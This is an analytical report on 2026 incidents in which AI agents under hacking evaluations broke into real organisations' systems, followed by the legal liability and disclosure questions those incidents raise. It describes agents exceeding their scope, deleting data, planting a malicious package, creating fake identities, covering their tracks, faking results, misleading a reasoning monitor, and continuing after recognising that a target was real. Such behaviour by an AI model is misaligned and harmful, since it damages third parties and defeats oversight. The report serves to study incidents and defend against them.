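On 4 July, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory took it offline, and investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The next day, agents were back on the internet. The people who handled the outage had not understood the significance of the message board. OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded faster to some early signals.

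Training had also encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded the research model for exploiting the surrounding computer systems to get around broken tasks, and that this became more common during one training run.

#### How much METR could check

Two METR staff members and one researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and could question OpenAI's researchers. METR took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI chose the dates to investigate and could remove confidential information. METR says the removals were not important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

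The investigators could not run the research model that led the attack. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, to read most of the material, and acknowledge that they might not have noticed if it had lied. The Decoder reports that METR's own standard for a thorough investigation includes being able to run every model involved and reproduce its behaviour. The OpenAI investigation was incomplete by that standard, though its account of the agents' messages is detailed and often unflattering to the company.

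METR also found that agents had faked some results in at least 96 of the transcripts. All the examples it noticed were small, obvious tests. Even so, an evaluator that relies on an agent's log to reconstruct an intrusion needs other records to check the log against.

### The Australian government systems

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent also entered a portal belonging to Services Australia, a government agency that administers public benefits and health payments. The intrusion became public in September. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) dates it to 18 June and reports that the agent was researching public spending on medicines.

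Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, describe the breached system as a Medicare data portal containing private information. OpenAI's agents did not reach individuals' medical records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said they had accessed both public and non-public data, according to The Information's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government, Prime Minister Says*. OpenAI apologised on 29 September for its handling of the breaches, including its delay in telling the government. ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) reports that the company disclosed another intrusion into an Australian agency on 2 October.

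Controls that apply only to hacking tests would probably have missed this case, because the agent was looking up medicine spending and had no obvious reason to break into anything.

### Anthropic and the contractor's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. It found three incidents involving six runs. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in records the first search had missed.

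All four incidents occurred in capture-the-flag exercises that Irregular built. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open. The prompts also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag, and Anthropic had switched off its hacking safeguards.

The most serious harm occurred because Irregular had invented a target company whose name happened to match a real website's domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the invented company, found the real one online and attacked it. It took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. According to Anthropic's September assessment, the model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The July report had not mentioned the deletion, which falls under the CFAA's definition of damage.

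OpenAI reports a very similar incident in one of Irregular's tests, in which an OpenAI model attacked a real website whose domain matched the name of the invented target, then found and used credentials to operate the site. Irregular found no effect beyond that site's own data.

In the second Anthropic incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It first tried to find payment credentials and cryptocurrency so that it could pay for a phone number and open an account there. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. Mythos 5 used credentials from that machine to enter the company's database. It had no information about the company when it uploaded the package.

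An internal research model caused the third incident. When it could not reach its intended target, it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped after identifying the system as real and unrelated to the exercise.

The fourth incident, in January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model tried to abandon its task, could not, and then broke into third-party systems. Anthropic has not examined this incident as closely as the others, but its preliminary view is that it was no more severe.

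After finding the fourth case, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records, including many from outside hacking tests. Simple checks for signs of internet use selected 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

#### From operational failure to misaligned behaviour

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models' alignment. The harness is the software that runs the model as an agent, and alignment is a model's tendency to behave as its developers intend. The company argued that the models had been told they were in a simulation and believed it, arguably with good reason.

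Mythos 5's reasoning seemed to support this. Early in its run, it noted that uploading the package to the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that it must be in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. But Anthropic later concluded that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

For its September assessment, Anthropic restarted the models from points in the original runs and changed the evidence in front of them. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the run's history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic therefore concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that let it continue.

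Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning". It also found recklessness, meaning a willingness to cause harm in order to finish a narrow task. The two problems took different forms in the other models:

- Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.
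- The research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a complete replica. It stopped once it realised its mistake, but in most of the reruns it continued, so the original outcome may have been lucky.

The September interpretation is more convincing because it rests on experiments as well as the models' own explanations. It makes it harder to blame only the false prompt, especially as Anthropic had already described milder forms of both problems in published reports on its models. The operational failure is still just as important, since Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environment had been sealed.

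In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer models Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did so about 30% of the time, but only after their output correctly identified the environment as simulated. The 30% rate therefore may not predict what they would do on the real internet.

Anthropic has also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation lasting at least eight weeks. METR gets access to records from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

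### AISI's permitted connection

AISI, by contrast, deliberately gave its agents internet access. In late July it tested seven models in 122 runs on two cyber ranges. The prompt specified which networks were in scope but not what the agents could do on the internet, and it included no instruction against deceiving people.

AISI found 19 actions outside the test's limits. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not fully independent, because some agents reused accounts and files that others had left on the code-sharing platform GitHub.

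In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent real people messages, some with harmful files attached.

The maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI recorded some limited effects outside the test but found no resulting harm. It acknowledges that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

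AISI is not sure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. In several runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the permitted limits. But agents also exceeded those limits in some runs where they had everything they needed.

The attempt to look harmless differs from Anthropic's four incidents, in which Anthropic found that Claude never tried to conceal evidence. That finding does not cover AISI's tests of Mythos 5, which Anthropic plans to assess separately.

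### How the cases compare

Google and Meta also reported that models had hacked real organisations during testing, according to Johnson's article on federal cyber recommendations. The table compares the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI cases in which the agent had a hacking task and the evaluator described its behaviour in some detail.

| Case | Did the evaluator intend internet access? | Did the prompt state the scope? | Did the model recognise a real target? | Did it stop? |
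|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | No | It named the flaw to use and ruled out other methods | Many agents did | A few refused; most of those on the board joined |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | No | No | Yes, in all four runs | No |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | No | No | It considered the possibility, then dismissed it | No |
| Anthropic, research model | No | No | Yes, late in the run | Yes, though most reruns continued |
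| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | No | No | Not yet assessed in depth | It tried to abandon the task, then broke in |
| AISI, mainly Mythos 5 | Yes | It named the networks but set no rules for the internet | Unclear | AISI ended the runs |

Recognising a real target was not enough to make an agent stop. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real in all four runs and continued each time. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack, although many of them had recognised that it was out of bounds.

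Many of the agents also had no workable way to finish their assigned task. Some of ExploitGym's tasks were probably impossible, two of Anthropic's models could not reach their intended targets, and AISI's faulty prompt made a solvable task look hopeless. A human tester would tell the client that the test was broken, but these agents had usually been rewarded for persistence, and at least one could not quit when it tried.

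### What evaluators changed

#### Network limits

OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research environment where the agents had used it. It is also barring high-risk work from reaching the internet, directly or through another service, and now enforces that rule with separate controls around each agent's sandbox and around the wider network. This addresses the main weakness in July, when OpenAI had blocked direct access but agents could still reach a service that was online.

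AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for a test and is adding detailed network controls to its cyber ranges. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that outside evaluators' hacking tests should, by default, connect only to the model, and that someone should verify this before every evaluation. If a test of an unreleased model needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

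#### Live monitoring

AISI detected its incident through general security monitoring on 28 July, three days after the activity began. Staff then stopped the runs within an hour, so faster detection could have prevented much of the activity. Anthropic's four incidents involved runs of about 10 to 34 hours, which also left plenty of time to intervene.

Anthropic now has a monitor that can block an attempt to escape the test environment before the action runs, then end the task and alert a person. AISI is introducing monitoring that can flag or block actions during a test. OpenAI requires monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning (training by reward). For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that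 its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

That estimate comes from running the monitor on an incident OpenAI had already studied, so the monitor may do less well on a new one. Monitors that read a model's reasoning can also be misled by it. Anthropic found that one of its newer monitors, which reviews records after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. The company's live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour.

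#### Explicit scope

Anthropic now asks evaluators to state the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries in every prompt, much as a written scope does for a human tester. They should phrase the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies if someone leaves a connection open. In that case, the statement "You do not have internet access" would be false and may lead the model to treat real systems as part of the simulation.

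Clearer prompts will probably help with models like Opus 4.7, which responded to signs that an attack was unauthorized. Such prompts are less likely to stop agents like OpenAI's, which already had a limit on methods and spent days trying to get around it. Anthropic and AISI therefore also want evaluators to check that each task can be solved within its limits. OpenAI is training its models to ask for clarification or stop when a task is broken.

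#### Contractor checks

Anthropic paused hacking tests of its unreleased models by outside organisations, and resumed them only under new conditions. It asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to commit to rules on isolation, scope and monitoring. Before a test begins, the contractor should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and try to escape. This check should run under close human supervision, with no internet connection and ideally inside a second sandbox. The model must stop and report if it gets out.

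The contractor carries out most of these checks itself. Neither Irregular nor Anthropic noticed the open connection before the incidents, so the arrangement would be stronger if the developer also tested the connection independently before supplying the model. OpenAI announced a review of its arrangements with outside testers, covering who approves internet access, how both sides agree on scope and when a test must stop. Irregular is preparing a paper on safe testing practices, and OpenAI plans to contribute.

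## Who is legally responsible for an agent's intrusion

None of the evaluators involved in the 2026 intrusions reported telling an agent to enter a stranger's system, which makes a hacking case against an evaluator difficult. A court must identify the person or company that entered the system, because a language model can't be a defendant. It must then find that this person or company had the intention or knowledge the statute requires.

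### Tools, employees and intent

Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 to replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on the Hugging Face attack. According to Johnson, Ohm said the result would "read like a criminal indictment" and include the defendant's confession.

The substitution shows how serious the conduct was, but it also changes the legal position. American courts can attribute an employee's intentions at work to the employer. For software, however, Wu quotes a standard statement of agency law that calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If an agent is a tool, its user has entered every system it enters, but the tool has no intent to attribute to the user. Treating the agent like an employee may supply an intent, but the law does not recognise software as a person who can form one. A prosecutor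 would need to rely on the tool theory for access and the employee theory for intent.

Ohm seems to accept that there is a gap in the law. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), Ohm also told the senators that existing law makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for what agents do, especially when no human intended the crime. Comparing an agent to an employee is therefore more persuasive as an argument for changing the law than as a description of current law.

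Former Justice Department officials Leonard Bailey and Kiran Raj doubt that the CFAA applies to these cases because they think the companies lacked the necessary intent. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, quotes Raj as saying it would be "a pretty big stretch" to claim that any of the companies was trying to hack anyone. Even if an agent meant to break in, Raj thinks a court would struggle to attribute that intent to the company.

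The Justice Department's manual supports them on timing, because the defendant must have had the necessary knowledge "at the time of the defendant's conduct". OpenAI says it learned of its agents' attack from Hugging Face days afterwards. If nobody at the company knew during the attack, what they learned later doesn't help the prosecution.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks repeated incidents now fill this gap. Kajunju told Johnson that only the first company could plausibly say it didn't know its models could behave this way, and that after a second, third or fourth incident, another intrusion is "at a minimum knowing".

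But knowing that agents sometimes break into strangers' systems is different from knowing that one is doing so now. Kajunju's argument shows that a company knew of a risk, which is usually evidence of recklessness or negligence. To prove that the company knew of a particular intrusion, a prosecutor would look for an employee who saw that an agent was in someone else's system and let the run continue. OpenAI's missed warnings come closer to this than most of the evidence, since one of its teams had seen agents on the internet in late May, but the alerts that followed in June and early July concerned OpenAI's own network.

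Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, which Alston & Bird expects to become important in these cases, a company can't avoid this by refusing to look. But the Supreme Court set a strict test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011): the defendant must have believed that the fact was highly probable and taken deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A contractor that sees the laboratory's name in an alert and turns off the alerts is therefore much closer to guilt than one that carelessly leaves its logs unread for a week because it is busy.

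Alston & Bird distinguishes between a user who orders a hack, one who gives an agent a broad goal that predictably leads to a hack, and one whose agent does something nobody could have anticipated. Cyber assessments don't match any of these cases exactly, because the evaluator orders a hack, but of a target it is entitled to attack. If the agent then attacks something else, a court would have to ask how predictable that was. The firm notes that ignored warnings or disabled safety controls could affect the answer.

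### The recklessness theory

Cohen and colleagues, three lawyers at Ballard Spahr, propose relying on recklessness where intent is lacking. They argue that a company is plausibly reckless if it tells a highly capable model to exploit software, disables the model's safeguards and leaves it some route to the internet. They cite (a)(5)(B), the CFAA offence that mentions recklessness.

Recklessness is enough for the damage, but the offence applies only to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization. An evaluator that gave too little thought to whether its agent might escape was at most reckless about the access, which makes the offence hard to apply.

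Neither *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021) nor the Robert Morris case held that carelessly releasing software amounts to intending to enter whatever it reaches. In *Bowen*, a federal court in Georgia let a CFAA claim proceed against Porsche over a remote software update that had caused unintended damage, but Porsche meant to send the update to the cars. Morris likewise meant his worm to enter other people's computers and misjudged what it would do there. Both cases help a claimant whose opponent chose to enter a system and then caused more harm than expected. They also show that a person can "access" a computer through software that runs without further direction.

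The recklessness theory becomes much stronger once somebody knows about the intrusion. Suppose the contractor's test lead notices on Saturday afternoon that the agent is in the laboratory's billing system and lets it continue because the results are interesting. The agent then deletes some invoices. A prosecutor could argue that the access was intentional from the moment the test lead let it continue, and recklessness about the invoices would be enough for the rest of the offence.

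Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record who approved each decision to remove a safeguard, what risks they considered and which containment measures they relied on. Such a record could rebut a charge of recklessness, but it could also show exactly what the company knew.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The best judicial guidance on who "accesses" a computer through an AI agent is *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a dispute about shopping that the Ninth Circuit decided on 4 August 2026. With that decision, it became the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to agentic AI, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

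The Assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. Amazon objected that the Assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent and that its use broke Amazon's terms. In March a district court ordered Perplexity to stop, relying on *Power Ventures*, in which users' consent was not enough once Facebook had refused permission. The Ninth Circuit lifted the order. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, had called the district court's decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to agents.

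The judges never reached the question of Amazon's permission, because they found that Perplexity probably had not accessed Amazon's computers at all. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains how they got there. They read "access" as entering a computer system, and "whoever" in the statute as a person, not a software tool. They then followed the messages:

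1. The Assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
2. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
3. The customer's computer communicates with Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, so it was the customer who entered Amazon's servers, with the Assistant's help. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the company's own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine. Wu adds that the judges resolved ambiguity against liability because the CFAA is also a criminal statute, and they worried that Amazon's reading could turn ordinary customers into accomplices.

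The ruling concerned a temporary order, so it is only a prediction about who would win on the evidence so far. The court also left room for a different result if a company controlled its agent more closely, if the agent had more autonomy or if the company's servers contacted the website directly. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI litigation, quotes the court as saying that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently". An agent that spends ten hours attacking a network without a human instruction is far more independent than the Assistant.

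#### When the evaluator is the user

OpenAI had no customer in the Hugging Face case. It chose the task, ran the agents and supplied the computers they started from. If only a person or company can "access" a system, OpenAI is the obvious candidate. The agents sent some later commands through an application they had taken over at Modal, but it would be strange to treat that application's owner, who was also a victim, as the intruder.

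Wu reaches a similar result. Wu would presume that a company shares its customer's permission while its agent carries out the customer's request, but would drop that presumption when the company uses the access for its own ends. A developer measuring its own model is acting for its own ends and has no customer's permission to share.

*Amazon v. Perplexity* therefore gives developers little protection when they test their own models. But a prosecutor would have to prove both that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's servers and that it did so intentionally.

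The ruling is less favorable to contractors. Suppose that in the hospital test the model runs on the developer's servers and sends instructions to the contractor's machine, which carries them out. This arrangement is very close to Perplexity's, with the contractor in the customer's place. On the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the contractor, not the developer, entered the laboratory's system. The laboratory could argue that the developer had more control than Perplexity did, but switching off the filters is weak evidence of that because it reduces the developer's control over the agent's actions.

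Another difference is that Amazon's customers wanted the Assistant to do what it did, whereas the contractor never asked its agent to enter the laboratory. The Ninth Circuit had no reason to consider this difference. A court could reasonably say that a person accesses the systems they direct an agent to use, and leave open who, if anyone, accesses the other systems the agent enters.

### What prosecutors may do

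Section 4 of Executive Order 14409, issued a month before the attack on Hugging Face, directs the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing the CFAA, the identity-fraud and wire-fraud laws and other criminal statutes against anyone who uses AI to "illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". It specifically mentions people who use AI agents to take data unlawfully and then use that data for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

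The order sets enforcement priorities among existing offences, and the word "illegally" limits it to conduct that is already an offence. Alston & Bird also reads it as a signal about enforcement that leaves the scope of the CFAA unchanged. Cohen and colleagues therefore overstate its effect when they suggest that companies may now face liability "that did not exist just a few months ago". A victim cannot use the order to demand a prosecution, because section 5 creates no enforceable rights.

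When Tucker reported on 24 September, the FBI had not announced an investigation into any of the intrusions. Its director, Kash Patel, had told Congress the week before that the bureau should pursue people who create rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act", a description that fits none of the evaluators. Attorney General Todd Blanche promised more broadly to investigate "if anyone associated with AI violates criminal law".

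These remarks don't bind anyone, and prosecutors generally have five years to bring a federal charge. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, told Tucker that if a recklessly tested agent did substantial damage, the department would have to decide whether to make an example of the company. For the reasons above, the department would probably have to prove more than recklessness to win.

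### Claims by the victims

A victim's most obvious claim is under the CFAA, and Hugging Face could probably show more than $5,000 in investigation costs. But that claim has the same problem with intent as a prosecution. California's hacking statute, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, is a little more promising. The Ninth Circuit noted that it defines access more broadly than the CFAA and covers a person who causes access. An evaluator that starts an agent arguably causes the agent's access, although the main offences still require the person to act knowingly.

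Negligence avoids most of this because it does not require intent. The victim has to show that the evaluator owed it a duty of care, fell short of what a reasonable evaluator would have done, and so caused a loss that the law compensates. Kajunju's point about repeated incidents is strong here, because each incident makes the next easier to foresee. Uren (2026), in *Bring On the AI Lawsuits*, describes the intrusions as close to foreseeable failures that reasonable controls would have prevented.

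The evaluators have supplied much of the evidence themselves by admitting delays and tightening their rules. A future claimant would cite Anthropic's new isolation check as proof of what reasonable care requires, particularly when suing an evaluator that skipped it.

In a negligence claim, the kind of loss may be a bigger obstacle than proving carelessness. Many American courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, and a company that paid investigators to find out that an intruder had read some files has lost little besides money. The owner of the website whose records Claude Opus 4.7 deleted has a better argument that the evaluator damaged something. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), so its customers might consider claims too, but they would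 have to show what loss the access caused them.

A defendant could also blame the victim. OpenAI's agents used credentials they found on the internet, and OpenAI might argue that whoever exposed those credentials should bear part of the cost.

Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the evaluators to someone who owned a tiger and left the cage unlocked, though he was unsure how far the comparison goes. If courts took it literally, victims would have an even easier claim, because the common law generally holds the keeper of a wild animal liable for the harm it does, even if the keeper was careful. A court would have to extend that rule to software, and it might hesitate to hold a careful evaluator liable as readily as a careless one.

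#### AB 316

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, covers claims that AI caused harm. A defendant that developed, modified or used the AI can't escape liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. In a Californian negligence case, for example, OpenAI could not simply answer that its agents had chosen to attack Hugging Face.

The state law does not create a claim or lower the standard of proof. A defendant can still argue that it took reasonable care, that nobody could have foreseen the harm or that another company was at fault. An evaluator sued under the CFAA can also still argue that none of its staff intended to enter the system, because intent is an element of the federal claim and a state law can't remove it.

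### California's suit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, neither of which depends on whether anyone at OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face.

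The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure sandboxes under constant oversight, while it broke its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that the safeguards were inadequate. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and rejects the "rogue" AI description because, it says, OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports a further allegation that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

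The claim about misleading assurances looks like the stronger of the two because a court can compare what OpenAI promised with what it did, and OpenAI's own reports describe much of what it did. The complaint alleges that the company "ignored or missed" signs of trouble. The trial may depend on which it was, because OpenAI could more plausibly claim to have believed its assurances if it missed the signs than if it ignored them.

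Public nuisance covers interference with rights shared by a community or a large number of people. An attack on one company doesn't obviously qualify, even if it lasted two and a half days. Bonta argues that the nuisance is OpenAI's continuing way of testing, which could put almost any internet-connected product or service at risk. Even if that is true, a court would have to accept a risk to everyone as an interference with a public right, before most of the harm has occurred.

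Bonta wants $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation by both defendants, the total would be about $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. Counting each customer misled by the assurances could make the total enormous. Bonta also asks for restitution and any profits from the practices. A court order is the remedy most likely to change how OpenAI tests, because OpenAI could not revise it as it can its own safety commitments. Even a complete victory for Bonta would not pay for Hugging Face's investigation, so the victims would still need to bring their own claims.

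OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out one company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, and said the company would keep working with the Attorney General's office. But the complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

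The reply that every developer has had this problem works better as a complaint about fairness than as a defence. If true, it suggests that the problem is hard to solve, but it also makes it harder for any developer to call the next intrusion unforeseeable.

### Developers and contractors

Developers and contractors can decide by contract who pays for an intrusion, but the contract binds only them. If the contractor in the hospital example promised to cover the developer's losses, the laboratory could still sue the developer, which would then have to recover the money from the contractor. A small testing company can pay only what its assets and insurance cover. In California, defendants who share the fault are generally each liable for all of the victim's economic loss, so a victim has good reason to include the richest one in the lawsuit.

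The table shows how the theories above apply to the hospital test if the model ran on the developer's servers and the contractor's machine carried out the model's instructions.

| Party | Did it "access" the laboratory's system? | What a negligence claim would focus on |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Probably not, on the reasoning in *Amazon v. Perplexity* | Supplying the model without filters, and failing to check the contractor's isolation |
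| Contractor | It is the likeliest candidate, though it never asked for this access | The open route to the laboratory, the agent's instructions and the lack of live monitoring |
| Government institute | No, because it didn't run the agent | Asking for the filters to come off, if the law allows a claim against it |
| Hospital | No | Leaving the laboratory's password where the agent could find it, and failing to block the route |

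AB 316 would stop the developer and the contractor from blaming the model, but they could still blame each other. In the tests that Irregular built for Anthropic, each company could cite the misunderstanding that left the connection open. A court would want to know which company had agreed to check the connection. If the contract didn't make that clear, both companies may have failed to take enough care.

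Before a contractor accepts a model with its filters off, the contract should therefore name who verifies the isolation, who can stop a run, who keeps the logs and who compensates the people whose systems the agent enters. The logs matter because a company without them will struggle to show what happened.

### State testers

AISI and CAISI have no general exemption from the hacking laws, so on a criminal charge they would rely on lack of knowledge, as a company would. AISI could also argue that its staff intended their agents to attack ranges they were entitled to attack, because section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act requires the intended access to be unauthorised. That argument would fail for any official who learned that an agent was in a stranger's system and let it continue, so AISI's quick shutdown after it detected its own incident would count in its favour.

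The Crown Proceedings Act 1947 generally lets people sue a British government department for its staff's negligence much as they would sue a private employer. Someone harmed by an AISI test could therefore sue for compensation in Britain, although British courts restrict claims for purely financial loss.

An American victim would find it harder to sue AISI in American courts, where foreign states are generally immune. The exceptions include some injuries in the United States, but in *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), a federal appeals court dismissed a claim that Ethiopia had infected an American's home computer with spyware, because part of the alleged wrong had taken place abroad. Britain could make the same argument about agents that AISI ran from London.

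For CAISI, the main route is the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the United States for its employees' negligence. The Act has several exceptions that matter here:

- It protects discretionary decisions based on policy. The government could argue that connecting a test to the internet was one of these. That argument would be much weaker if an employee had broken a mandatory rule on isolation.
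- It does not cover independent contractors, so a victim of a test that CAISI had outsourced would probably have to sue the contractor.
- It excludes claims that arise in a foreign country, which would be a serious problem for an Australian hospital.

If the protections for state testers prevent a victim from suing the institute over a loss, the victim has more reason to sue the private company that supplied the model or ran the test. Those companies may want a government to promise to cover such claims before they agree to remove a model's filters.

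### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed to fill the gap in the CFAA by making the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. Hawley promoted the idea at the September hearing, and Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that the two had introduced a bill to amend the CFAA, the AI Agent Accountability Act.

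According to 葉, the bill has different liability tests for operators and developers. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable measures against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of it. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could prosecute operators and developers who commit, attempt or conspire to commit the CFAA's hacking offences.

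The developer's test would change the result in many of the 2026 cases because it doesn't require that anyone meant to enter the victim's system. A developer that runs a cyber assessment could hardly deny knowing that its agent might be able to hack, since the assessment measures that ability. Liability would depend almost entirely on whether the developer's precautions were reasonable. That is also the question in a negligence case, but here the possible penalties would include prison, a risk Murphy wants executives to face.

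The test for holding an operator liable seems harder to meet. A contractor that carelessly left a connection open might not have known that its agent would do damage, and could escape liability even when the developer that trusted it does not. That would be odd, because the contractor is often better placed to prevent the intrusion. A developer that publishes its model's weights has a different problem, because it can't maintain safeguards on copies that other people run and modify.

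Bailey doubts that amending the CFAA would help much, because laws of this kind are supposed to be neutral about technology. An alternative would be to make it an offence to recklessly release software that is likely to enter other people's systems. That would cover worms as well as AI agents, and hold the contractor and the developer to the same standard.

The bill faces political resistance. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's call for new regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. But the administration isn't united behind the developers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on 15 September that the best way to guarantee safety is to make the people who create the technology "liable for what they build and generate". He also opposed the exemptions he said AI labs were seeking.

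## Telling victims, regulators and the public after an intrusion

An evaluator whose agent enters a stranger's system may need to tell the organisation that owns it, a regulator and the public. A victim can sue only after learning of the intrusion, and in some of the 2026 cases only the evaluator could have told them.

When an AI assessment intrudes on an organisation's systems, the evaluators notify that organisation mostly by custom. A contract can require notice. Microsoft, for example, requires testers on its cloud to report that they have reached another customer's data. But an affected outside organisation usually has no contract with the evaluator. American courts sometimes expect people to warn others of a danger they have created, though the usual rule concerns physical harm. Statutes require only certain companies to report certain incidents to regulators. Telling the public is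 almost entirely voluntary. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report, and that governments want this to change.

### How quickly the evaluators gave notice

The dates below come from the investigations that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI published, all in 2026.

| Case | Intrusion | Detection by the evaluator | Notice to the victim | Publication |
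|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July, link to Hugging Face on 20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | 24 July | 27 July, with one organisation still unreached on 30 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | By the September report | September |
| AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | Before publication | 4 August |

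All three organizations acted quickly once they knew about the intrusions. AISI contained its case within about an hour of discovery and published a week later. Anthropic began its review on Thursday 23 July, found three incidents the next day and sent notices the following Monday. Waiting over a weekend makes little difference when an intrusion is already three months old, but it could matter a great deal when the intrusion is recent.

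Most of the delay in telling victims came before anyone had looked for intrusions. The first two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing and might never have known without the review. The fourth intrusion went undiscovered for about seven months.

Hugging Face found its intruder without help and announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack, and the companies began to realize that they were investigating the same incident.

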